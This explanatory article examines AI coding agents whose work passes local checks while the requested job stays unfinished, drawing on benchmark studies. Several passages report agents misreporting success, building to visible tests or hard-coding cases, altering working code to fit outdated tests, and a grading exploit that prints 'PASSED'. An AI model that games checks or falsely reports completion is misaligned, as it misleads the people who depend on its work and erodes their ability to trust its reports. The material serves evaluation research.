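# When AI Agents Finish Their Part but Leave the Whole Job Unfinished

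## What does it mean for work to be complete locally but unfinished overall?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, using a tool such as a terminal, a browser or a company's own systems, reading the result and choosing the next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the loop and determines when a run ends. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the harness and model as one unit because any test of an agent runs both.

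An agent's work is locally complete when it passes every check within the component, file or step where the agent did it. That work can still be globally unfinished, meaning that a person or system the request concerns lacks what was requested or has lost something that used to work. Most of the evidence on such cases comes from programming, and the example throughout is an invented but ordinary programming job.

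An online shop has an orders service, a program that stores orders and provides them to other programs on request. Each order has an `address` field containing a single line of text. The shop wants customers to be able to correct a delivery address after ordering, so a manager asks an agent to rename the field `delivery_address` and split it into street, city, postcode and country. The agent makes the change in the repository that holds the service's code and change history. It then updates the service's tests, confirms that they pass and reports that the job is done.

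The website still reads `address` to fill in the order page, and so does a mobile app that customers have already installed and the shop cannot replace at will. A nightly billing export copies `address` onto invoices. The support team's written instructions, which no test covers, tell staff to look for `address` when a customer rings about a lost parcel. All four are downstream clients, meaning programs, teams or people that rely on the component that changes.

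Renaming a field can break a program even though no information is lost, because programs look up fields by their exact names. Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a set of rules for designing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), treats a rename as "remove and add": a service may add the new field, but must not remove the old one within the same major version. The rules also forbid changing an existing field's type, so the agent could not have solved the problem by keeping the old name for the new four-part address. A website that has always received the address as one line of text has no code to handle four parts. Either the rename or the new type would be a breaking change, meaning that a client that used to work no longer does.

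### The states that people call "done"

When the agent has written the code, nothing has run yet, and the service may not start. Few people would defend calling this "done", though the word sometimes means this in a status update.

Next, the service's own tests pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes a benchmark of real bug reports, explains the two kinds of test commonly used to grade coding agents. A fail-to-pass test fails before the requested change and should pass after it. A pass-to-pass test passed before and must still pass, so it catches damage to existing behaviour. In the shop, a fail-to-pass test would fetch an order and look for the postcode in its new place, and a pass-to-pass test might confirm that the order's total still adds up. An old test that reads `address` was the only check in the repository that could have revealed the break. The agent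 had good reason to rewrite it, since the manager asked for a new name, and it now confirms the new behaviour. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review) to validate one specific change. OpenAI's complaint is that such narrow tests can reject good solutions, but they can also accept a change that leaves the website blank.

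Then a reviewer approves the pull request and merges it into the main version of the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents. Roughly half of those that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged). The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not read the result as a limit on what agents can do. Not all the rejections bear on unfinished work, since some concerned style and others a fix that did not work or that broke other code. Even a merge does not show that the whole job is finished. The reviewer of the orders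 service sees the lines that changed in that service, but not the website's code, which is in another repository.

Customers notice nothing until deployment, when the new version starts running on the shop's servers. Order pages lose their addresses within minutes, and that night the billing export fails or, worse, succeeds with blank invoices. Most people would say the change is now closer to "done", but the shop works less well than before. GitLab, a company that makes tools for software teams, found a similar ambiguity about "done" in its own rules. GitLab's *Refine Definition of Done to be MR merge time and Production Done* proposes separating what a change needs before merging from what it needs to work in production.

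Developers can then adapt the clients. The shop controls its website and export, so it can change both the same day. The phone app's code can be updated in its repository long before customers have the new version on their phones. (Release practices that keep both fields working during this transition are covered later.) The adapted parts also have to work together, which is harder to achieve than changing each one. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, includes a real case involving two programs, oauth2-proxy and Higress. When a user's login session refreshed, several cookies were merged into one header and the login failed. The fix required oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately, and the login remained broken if only one program was changed.

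Chen and colleagues call this property joint necessity and require it of every task in their benchmark. With two repositories, A and B, the fail-to-pass tests must pass when both have the new code and fail in the other three combinations of old and new. For N repositories, they run all 2<sup>N</sup> combinations. Doing only half of the shop's rename does more harm than doing only half of the login repair, because it takes away something customers had rather than just failing to help.

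Even with every client adapted, a customer may be unable to do what prompted the request. If the website displays the four-part address but has no form for editing it, customers cannot correct their addresses even though the code supports it. What counts is user-reachable state, which is what the intended user can do or see in the running system, as opposed to what the code contains.

SAM, an open-source platform where users type a task and a coding agent carries it out, had a failure of this kind. In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes how AI agents, which write most of the platform's code, rebuilt its task system in eight pull requests, with 828 passing tests in the user-interface package alone. On the first real trial, the system rented a machine, set up a workspace, registered a session and marked the task as in progress. Half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace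 and found the coding agent idle at an empty prompt, because no part of the system had sent it the task. The function that was supposed to create an agent session, judging by its name, only saved a record of one, and the agent itself started only when somebody connected with a browser. Each piece of work had left the delivery of the task to another piece. The code that ran the sequence left the rest to the remote machine, and the chat code stored the user's message for display, on the assumption that the agent got it elsewhere. The fix took one new entry point and about 629 lines.

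Raph argues that agents are more likely than human programmers to cause this failure, because an agent builds what the specification contains and does not ask about what is missing. One project is not enough to establish that, and Raph concedes that any team without a test of the complete path runs the same risk. The project does show that a feature can fail even when every component works.

In the last state, everyone who needs to know about the change knows about it. In the shop, this means the support team, whose instructions are wrong as soon as the change is deployed. This is a handoff, the point at which responsibility for unfinished work, or for using its result, passes to another person or agent. GitLab's *Definition of Done*, its checklist for features that take several merges, calls for tests of the main user journeys, validation in production, current user documentation and sign-off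 by product, design and engineering managers. It also suggests, as an option, including affected teams such as Finance or Support in the validation. A team that works through the list in order will tell the support team last, though it makes sense to tell them before deployment.

### Correct, sufficient, accurately reported

People who ask whether an agent did the job tend to conflate three questions: whether the work it did is correct, whether that work is enough for the request, and whether the agent's account of it is true. Anthropic uses a flight booking to separate the third question from the first two. An agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The orders example gives these combinations of answers.

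| Correct locally | Enough for the request | Report accurate | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Customers can correct an address, all clients work, and the agent reports this |
| Yes | No | No | Only the service has the new field; the agent announces that the job is done |
| Yes | No | Yes | Only the service has the new field; the agent names the four clients that still use the old one |
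| No | No | Yes | The service drops some foreign postcodes; the agent reports the failing test |
| No | No | No | The service drops some foreign postcodes; the agent reports that everything works |
| Yes | Yes | No | Everything works, but the agent claims a trial on the mobile app that it never ran |

The second row is the central case. It shows false success, in which the agent says a task is done but the state of the system shows that it isn't. The agent in the third row did the same work but honestly reported that the job was unfinished, so its manager can hold back the deployment, ask the agent to continue, or give the website to the web team before any customer sees a blank page. The agent in the last row does no harm this time, but it will cause problems later if its manager learns to trust its claims.

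These distinctions also appear in records of real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of episodes, written faulty code in 17.82% and misreported its own work in 22.58%; an episode could fall into more than one category. Faulty code and false reports occurred in the same session only 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, so an agent's coding errors are a poor guide to whether its reports are true. Because the percentages are shares of complaints rather than of all work, they leave out any client that broke after the conversation ended or that the developer repaired without comment.

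Passing tests can mislead even on the first question when the agent wrote the tests. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of changes across repositories, reports a task on the error-monitoring system Sentry and its companion Symbolicator that called for structured information about an exception. The agent instead had the sender transmit a plain name and the receiver accept one, and it wrote tests that used plain names too. The sender, receiver and tests were consistent with one another, but all three reflected the agent's misreading of the request.

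### Neither inability nor cheating

Leaving a job unfinished is different from being unable to do it. In the shop, the edit to the website is no harder than the edit to the service, so an agent that managed one could presumably manage the other. It either did not look for further work or looked and then stopped. Wang and colleagues saw both failures in runs of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-sol. Asked for a feature in three of Sentry's software kits, the agent narrowed the request to the Go kit and left the Python and Ruby kits unchanged. On another task, it recognised that two repositories needed changes but modified only one. On a third, it changed both of the right repositories but got the code wrong, which is much closer to plain inability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes a similar distinction between misunderstanding a task and understanding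 it but making mistakes in execution. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 things that go wrong in agents' work, lists "Stopping Too Early" as a separate entry.

A low score on a benchmark that requires changes to two repositories is weak evidence, on its own, that agents abandon jobs halfway. Chen and colleagues made easier versions of their two-repository tasks in which the agent had to change only one side. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 58.48% to 64.55%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 52.63% to 61.81%. Requiring changes to both sides therefore lowered scores by six to nine percentage points, but each model still failed more than a third of the tasks when it had to change only one. Some of those failures may also be mismatches between the two repositories, because a one-sided change must still work with the other repository.

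Cheating on tests is also a different problem. A cheating agent deletes the test that fails, or makes the service return the expected answer only when a test is running. Its local work is incorrect, and it has disabled the check that would have shown this. The agent in the orders example left valid tests that pass, so locking the test files against tampering would not fix the website. The two cases can look alike from outside, since the agent in the orders example also edited a test that read `address`, but they differ in whether the request called for the edit.

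### Where the whole job ends

All this assumes that somebody can say who the request concerns. That is easy for the shop's own website, but a warehouse contractor might have a script, unknown to anyone at the shop, that reads `address` every morning. Google's book on software engineering describes the general problem as Hyrum's Law, which says that with enough users of an API, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, whatever its makers promised. On this view, given enough time and users, even the most innocuous change breaks something. In the book's example, programmers rely on the order in which a program lists the items of an unordered set, although no one guarantees that order. Some languages now shuffle it to stop them, and some code uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers.

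No agent or human can check a change against everyone it might affect, so where the job ends is partly a choice. Google's compatibility rules reflect this. They are written for APIs with clients whose updates the service's owner cannot control, and a team that is the only caller of its own API can set its own requirements. The rules also note that a broad reading could forbid any change. GitLab lets a team call a feature complete with work outstanding if the team has moved the rest into well-scoped follow-ups with a clear justification. Wang and colleagues define the boundary of each task in advance as the repositories that need substantive changes to meet the request.

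An agent rarely has such a list. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in the details of an underspecified request while carefully controlling side effects. In the shop, that is a reason both to look for the website's code and to hesitate before changing it. For the orders example, the reasonable boundary includes the website, the app, the export and the support instructions, because all four belong to the shop and the agent could find them by searching or asking. The contractor's script falls outside until someone learns of it. The manager could also have set a narrower task by asking only for the new field on a test server and leaving the clients to the web team next week, in which case the agent's original change would have been the whole job.

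## How does an agent decide that it is finished?

In the simplest harness, a run ends when the model stops calling tools. Suppose the shop's manager sends the request about the `address` field. The harness passes it to the model with a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the orders repository. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model might then open a file, edit it and run the tests. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that in the company's coding agent, this cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. The message may be a question, but it is often a report that the job is done, like the one the manager received.

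Nothing in this loop compares the shop with the request. The harness can detect whether a reply contains a tool call, but not whether the website still shows addresses. Some harnesses have a submit tool that the model must call to end the run, but the model still decides when to call it. A run can also end when it reaches a limit on time, cost, steps or context (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

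A rule this simple can end a run by accident. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and modify other agents. On the ten tasks that called for changes to an existing product, the model Qwen3.6 submitted nothing, and its session typically ended right after it announced a plan. It ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, where a plan with no tool call would presumably end the turn just as a final report does. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, delivered on only four of the ten tasks, and on most of the others it worked until its budget ran out without submitting.

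### When nobody checks the work

Agents usually run some tests before they stop, so "done" tends to mean that tests the agent wrote or chose have passed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how well this works when an agent does one job after another with nobody checking. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is a written specification based on tests that the project's developers added at that point in its history. The agent gets the request in a fresh conversation, works on the code as the previous request left it, and submits when it believes it has met the specification. Hidden tests then grade the work, but the agent never learns the result and gets the next request whether or not it passed.

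On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains, where a chain is complete if its final code passes every hidden test. A large drop is expected, because an agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only about 36% of the time. The agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. In the other completed chains, they had repaired these failures by the end.

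An experiment by Cuadron and Gupta gives better evidence that mistakes spread. Five models continued working from a mistake they had not noticed, and they failed the next request 18 percentage points more often than after a request they had completed correctly, not counting failures inherited from the original mistake. Requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, so the researchers had three of the models try the same requests on the human developers' code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of them on its own broken code and 5.6% on the developers' code, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% and 13.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% and 13.1%, a difference that could be chance. When the earlier work had passed its checks, success on the next request differed by less than four points between agent-written and human-written code, so agents' code is not generally a bad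 base to build on.

A mistake carries forward because later work uses the faulty code. About 73% of the requests after the first in a chain involve a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced. The new conversation has no record that anything went wrong, so the agent sees only code that looks finished. The agent seldom goes back to fix the mistake. Across 55,545 graded requests, 8.6% caused a new failure, and another 18.3% caused no new failure but left an old one in place. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

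Agents also break earlier work that was right. In one chain of requests on cleo, a library for building command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels a programmer puts above a function to register it as a command. GPT-5.6 wrote them correctly. Request 9 asked that the three also work when stacked on one function. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it ought to preserve, saw that the latest commit had added the decorators, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a command on their own, and submitted the work after all 41 application tests it could see passed. The hidden test for request 9 passed too, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

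This is local completeness in a single repository. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, every test of the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a grader that checked only the new request would have accepted the work.

The agents ran a test tool before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). In a sample of 300 missed mistakes from earlier runs, at least 43 agents submitted after seeing a test fail that later also failed in the hidden grading, and their last output on that test still showed a failure.

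Asking an agent to review the finished work did not help much either. Ten models, which could write and run tests, each judged 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

Telling the agent that it had failed had more effect. After a failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, and gave it one round of repair before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model, but the share of chains in which a working test broke also rose by 3 to 9 points. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of mistakes when told only that verification had failed,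 and about 47% when told which tests had failed. The agents could therefore fix many of these mistakes and had stopped because they did not know about them. When two OpenAI models were told that correct work had failed, they resubmitted it unchanged only about 1% of the time. Most of their changes were harmless, but the agents evidently had no firm grounds for thinking that the work was right.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the benchmark covers only Python, many of the projects are small, and a language model wrote the specifications. When another model re-examined doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These cases are about a sixth of the failures, too few to overturn the main result.

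### When the agent can see the checks

The obvious remedy is to let the agent run the tests used to judge its work. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) tried this in *Building to the Test* with two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The agent received a working data table written in React, a framework for building web pages, and had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a reusable library that other programmers could put into their own applications. A hidden suite of 222 browser tests checked whether the new table behaved like the old one. The tests ran against a demo application because browser tests need a page that displays the table.

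In six of the 18 runs, the agent could not use the tests. In the other twelve, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the tests' code. Six of those twelve runs also included a warning to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal.

| Access to the 222 tests | Runs | Tests passed | Runs with part of the library missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
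| Could run them, with the warning | 6 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. The unit tests they wrote themselves did not check what happens when a user clicks and drags. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

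With the tests, the scores were almost perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo. Ma and colleagues examined four functions in each run: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. Of the 48 results, 8 had no working library code for the function, and 12 had library code that the demo never called. They confirmed the second kind by disabling the library code and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, whereas the same change to a properly connected library broke 12 of the 29. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported that 222 tests had passed (the official score was 221). It had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library in it, so a programmer who wanted a sortable table for another application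 would have had nothing to import.

The one low score among the twelve, 161, came from an agent that had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a genuine library, much like the agents without access did. The agents that used the tests also left out things the tests did not cover. All three Claude runs without access included their own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, while none of the six Claude runs with access included either.

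Claude did this in two of six runs and GPT-5.5 in five of six, but one task and two models are too few to show how common it is. The tests were fair, since a correct library would have passed them all. The written instructions asked for reusable parts in every run, but the agents often neglected that request while satisfying the tests, which they could measure their work against.

Wang, Qian and colleagues found a similar gap on a wider range of work. In their ten "creation" tasks, a coding agent builds a new agent from a written requirement, for example one that translates scientific PDFs. It can try its work on two visible cases and gets a score and comments each time. Six held-out cases then test the finished agent, including on stated requirements that the visible cases don't cover. Five models each attempted all ten tasks. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with a score of 90 or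 more out of 100, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

That average covers only those eleven runs and excludes tasks that involved modifying or optimising existing agents. The average for all 50 creation runs was 11.2, so a development score above 90 did not indicate a better product. Low scores often meant the product did not work at all. In 58% of the held-out trials that left a trace, it crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing valid.

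The most extreme of the eleven was a database analyst built by Qwen3.6. It looked for phrases from the two visible cases and ran prewritten queries for them, without calling a language model. It finished development at 96. Five of the six held-out requests ended almost at once with the message "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth also failed. Hard-coding of this kind is closer to cheating than to leaving a job unfinished, but fitting the visible cases was common in milder forms, appearing in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a change to an existing product.

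Increasing the number of visible cases from zero to two raised average scores by about 30 points on two tasks. Increasing it from two to four added nothing on one task and lowered the score on the other, though each condition had only three runs and the results varied widely. Specific feedback did not always help either. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten runs on existing products, the feedback named a requirement that the agent was violating, and the delivered version still violated it. Nine of those ten runs used all five permitted submissions, so most of them may have stopped because they reached the limit, not because the agent thought it had finished.

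### Why agents stop too soon

Four explanations are in circulation, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best supported explanation is that an agent's checks share the mistakes of its work, as in the Sentry case, where the tests repeated the agent's misreading of the request. Cuadron and Gupta tested part of this by having four models write tests from the specification alone. The developers' correct code passed those tests in only 30% to 56% of cases, so the misreading can begin before the agent writes any code. The three OpenAI models used as reviewers also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', although they weren't told which model had written each one. They accepted their own correct code more often too, so part of the difference may be a general preference for familiar code.

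A check can also mislead without sharing the agent's mistake. The unit tests in the data-table runs were too narrow, and in tests by the payments company Stripe, some agents read an error as proof of success. Existing tests can also be out of date. In another of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, Fable 5 only had to add a function to a small library, but it noticed that two old tests were failing because an earlier request had changed the format they checked. It changed the working code to suit the old tests, which broke two of the hidden tests, and reported "All 87 tests pass". No experiment so far has measured how many early stops come from wrong checks, how many from narrow ones and how many from outdated ones.

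Training is a plausible cause, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers have trained coding models by rewarding them when tests pass, and a model trained this way might learn to treat passing tests as the end of the job. The data-table runs fit this explanation, since one GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". They also fit a simpler explanation, that any worker with one clear measure of progress gradually comes to aim for it. Ma and colleagues leave the question open. Settling it would require training two versions of the same model with different rewards and giving them the same task.

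Agents may also leave work unfinished because they lose track of requirements during long runs. *Coherence Collapse*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, is a framework for diagnosing agents that find the right part of the code but fail in their later actions. But agents also drop requirements in short runs. In BOBA, each request had its own conversation and a specification that was typically about 500 words long, and the typical agent made between 9 and 37 model calls per request. A model that classified the failures still attributed about one in seven to an unimplemented part of the specification, and that share hardly changed from the start of a chain to its end.

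Long conversations may even have helped. In earlier BOBA runs that kept a single conversation through the whole chain, four models got every request right in 44% to 66% of chains. With a fresh conversation for each request, the same four scored 33% to 36% on a similarly strict count. The comparison is rough because some model settings also differed, but it suggests that forgetting earlier work can hurt results more than carrying a long history does.

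What an agent leaves out can cause failures later. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave agents several bugs to fix in succession, then retried the later ones from a perfect starting point. Of 663 failures on the second and third bugs, 318 disappeared, which means the agent's own earlier work had caused them. When the researchers could trace such a failure to a single file, the cause was more often something the agent had left out than an unnecessary change.

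The last explanation, still conjecture, is that agents wrap up early as they near their context limit. Zhou and colleagues also list exceeding the limit in their catalogue, but they do not test whether nearing it makes agents stop early. The limit cannot account for most of the failures in BOBA, where every request began with an empty conversation and only 11 of 2,800 first attempts ran out of context or tool time. In all 18 data-table runs, the agent ended the run itself, without reaching any limit. An agent could still hurry well before it reaches a limit. A direct test would give the same agent the same task with different amounts of its context already full.

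## How can a benchmark measure what the user ends up with?

When an agent stops because its own checks pass, an outside check is needed to show whether the job is finished. A benchmark provides one by giving agents the same tasks in prepared copies of a computer system, then running a program called the grader to check the resulting system. For the shop's address field, the grader could run the orders service's tests, read the orders database, or open the website as a customer would and try to correct an address. The agent's original change would pass the first check and might pass the second, but would fail the third.

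### Tests, databases and side effects

Most coding benchmarks grade with a repository's tests. *UTBoost* (2025) describes the procedure for SWE-bench, the best-known of these, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent gets a report of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it returns a patch (a set of edits). The grader runs fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on the patched code and counts the task as solved only if both kinds pass. Once the tests exist, grading another agent takes little work and no human judgement, so the method is good for tracking whether agents can fix a fault without breaking the code around it. But the tests check only what is in the repository, so they don't check the shop's website, which is outside it.

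The tests also have to run in an environment the agent could not have altered. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, ran them in the sandbox the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) showed that a script could get full marks there without touching the source code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The revised version applies the patch to a fresh copy of the system and runs the tests on that copy.

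Many jobs leave their result in a database, which a grader can inspect directly. In tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records under a written policy. Each task specifies in advance what the database should contain once the agent has handled the request correctly. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with that required state and checks that the agent gave the customer any facts the task called for. The agent can take any route to that result, but telling the customer that a refund is on its way earns no credit if the database contains no refund. The method needs requests with a single correct outcome, and real customers' requests don't always have one.

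The 2025 successor, tau2-bench, adds a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. The agent may have to talk the customer through switching mobile data back on, and the grader then checks whether the simulated phone has a working connection. This comes closer to measuring what the user ends up with, because the check covers the customer's phone, which the agent cannot change directly.

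AppWorld, by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues (2024), simulates nine everyday apps, including ones for shopping, payments and email. Its grader compares the apps' databases before and after the run. Some tests check for the changes the request required, and others fail if the agent changed anything it had no reason to touch. Suppose an agent is asked to correct the postcode on one shop order and also changes it on all of that customer's past orders. A grader that checked only the one order would pass this work, but AppWorld's would fail it. Tau-bench would fail it too, since it counts any difference from the required state as a failure, but AppWorld's tests can also accept several correct outcomes.

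*ClawMark* (2026) extends state checks to office work. Each of its 100 tasks lasts two to six simulated working days and uses files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet. Between days, new messages arrive and records change, sometimes without notice. Programs then inspect the services directly instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. One task involves a claim for ¥1.2 million of fire damage and has 22 checks over six days. One check fails if the agent approves or rejects the claim before the fire department's final report arrives.

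Across seven models, agents failed 31.6% of all ClawMark checks. They failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had entered their result in the right system, so an agent can work out the right answer and still leave the next person with an unchanged record. They also failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed an unannounced change.

A state check covers only the records it reads. The shop's database could hold correct four-part addresses while every order page was blank, and a grader would have to use the product to catch that.

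### Using the finished product

Stripe's first benchmark measures what the user ends up with. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho, March 2026) describes 11 environments that test whether agents can write the code connecting a business to Stripe's payment services. Each environment is a realistic starting project with code, databases and scripts, plus keys to Stripe's test system, where purchases involve no real money. All the models ran in a harness based on the open-source agent goose, with a terminal, a browser and tools for searching Stripe's documentation.

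The benchmark had three kinds of tasks. Backend tasks covered server work such as migrating data or moving to a new version of Stripe's API. Full-stack tasks also included the pages that customers see, and required the agent to use a browser. The third kind, which Stripe calls a "gym", was a set of exercises on one product, such as subscriptions.

In most tasks, the graders were fixed tests that operated the finished software through API calls, an automated browser or both. Some also checked the records the software had created at Stripe. For example, a grader could make a payment on the new page and then check Stripe's test system for a matching successful Checkout Session, the record of a customer's visit to the payment page. A page that only displays "Payment complete" would fail.

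Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four full-stack tasks, which Liang and Ho had expected models to struggle with. GPT-5.2 did best on the two gym sets, averaging 73%. The best runs took 63 turns on average. One full-stack task asked the agent to replace an old card form with Stripe's Checkout page, buy something through it and submit the session's ID. In one run, the agent paid with Link, Stripe's digital wallet, although nobody had specified a payment method. In one gym exercise, agents had to work out the API calls behind 20 ready-made payment pages, and they got over 80% of the settings right. On one page, the best agent opened a drop-down menu to find options that were hidden at first.

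Some agents failed because they misread their own checks. One task was to upgrade Stripe's software library across a breaking change while keeping a few server functions working as before. Some agents tested the upgrade by sending requests about customers who did not exist. The server returned a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request, and the agents took this as proof of success. One wrote, "Good, the endpoint is working", and moved on to the next. The error showed that the endpoint could be reached and that it passed on Stripe's error message, but an upgrade that broke every request about a real customer could have produced the same error. In a better run, the agent wrote scripts to create test data and tried the functions on that.

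While another agent was filling in the payment form, one of its actions selected the frame around the form, so its later typing did not reach the fields. Refreshing the page or clicking elsewhere would have fixed this, but the agent decided that it could not recover and ended the task.

InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* points out that the post gives no overall success rate. An average of 92% does not mean that 92% of the integrations worked. The difference matters because, as Liang and Ho write, for a business on Stripe "a mostly correct integration is a failure". Even a successful purchase in a browser leaves some faults undetected. For example, a grader that buys one item once cannot test for idempotency, the property that sending the same request twice does not charge the customer twice. Practitioners quoted by InfoQ say that many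 evaluations of agents miss this property.

### Turning checks into a score

Suppose a task has n checks. Each check i has a weight w<sub>i</sub>, and p<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. The two basic scores for a run are:

partial score = (w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>) ÷ (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>)

full task success = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

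The second score is 1 only if every check passes, and a benchmark reports the average of each score over its tasks. The choice of score makes a large difference on ClawMark and three other benchmarks. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours each on average. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for codebases they knew well. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026), published in November, covers a new suite of 69 scenarios and 14 pairings of model and harness, so its results are not comparable with those from March.

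| Results from | Agent | Partial score | Full task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawMark* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| *ClawMark* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 20.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 16.7% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Average of 14 agents | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |

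Sonnet did slightly more of the work on ClawMark, with a headline weighted score of 75.8, but Opus completed more tasks in full, with a headline strict success rate of 20.0%. Each model ran each task only once, so either lead could be due to chance.

Stripe's 29.4% is the share of runs that met all the criteria Stripe considers necessary, which may not include every check. Both Stripe averages combine runs with and without a plugin that gives agents current guidance on Stripe's products. With the plugin, the 14 agents' average partial score rose from 75.8% to 80.6%, and their average strict pass rate rose from 25.3% to 33.4%. The two scores do not rise in proportion. The plugin raised Claude Opus 5.5's partial score by 2.7 points and its strict pass rate by 0.7, while Claude Fable 5.2 gained 4.1 and 14.8 points.

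LongCLI-Bench shows how an average can hide damage to features that already worked. It scores new requirements and existing behaviour separately, and the 50.7% in the table covers only the new requirements. Opus 4.6 averaged 99.1% on existing behaviour, but it kept all of that behaviour intact in only 78.3% of runs. The 50.7% average also hides how widely the runs varied, since 38.3% of them met less than 30% of the new requirements and 20% met all of them.

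The score for preserving existing behaviour is of little use by itself, because an agent that did nothing would score 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 left all existing behaviour intact in 88.3% of runs, more than any other model, but averaged only 25.3% on the new requirements. Feng and colleagues suggest that it broke less because it changed less.

A partial score is most useful for comparing agents that rarely finish and for finding out where they fail. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so full task success hardly separates them. Partial scores separate Gemini 3.8 Flash, which averages 40.0%, from the other three, which average between 32.2% and 33.5%. Full task success is the better measure for someone who wants to use the result without repairing it.

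A third score covers repetition. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs it to succeed every time, so tau-bench introduced a measure known as pass^k, the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes r attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

success in all k runs = C(c, k) ÷ C(r, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four successes in five attempts, the estimated chance that every run succeeds is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, for two runs and zero for five. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 99.97% of the time, but all five will only 33% of the time.

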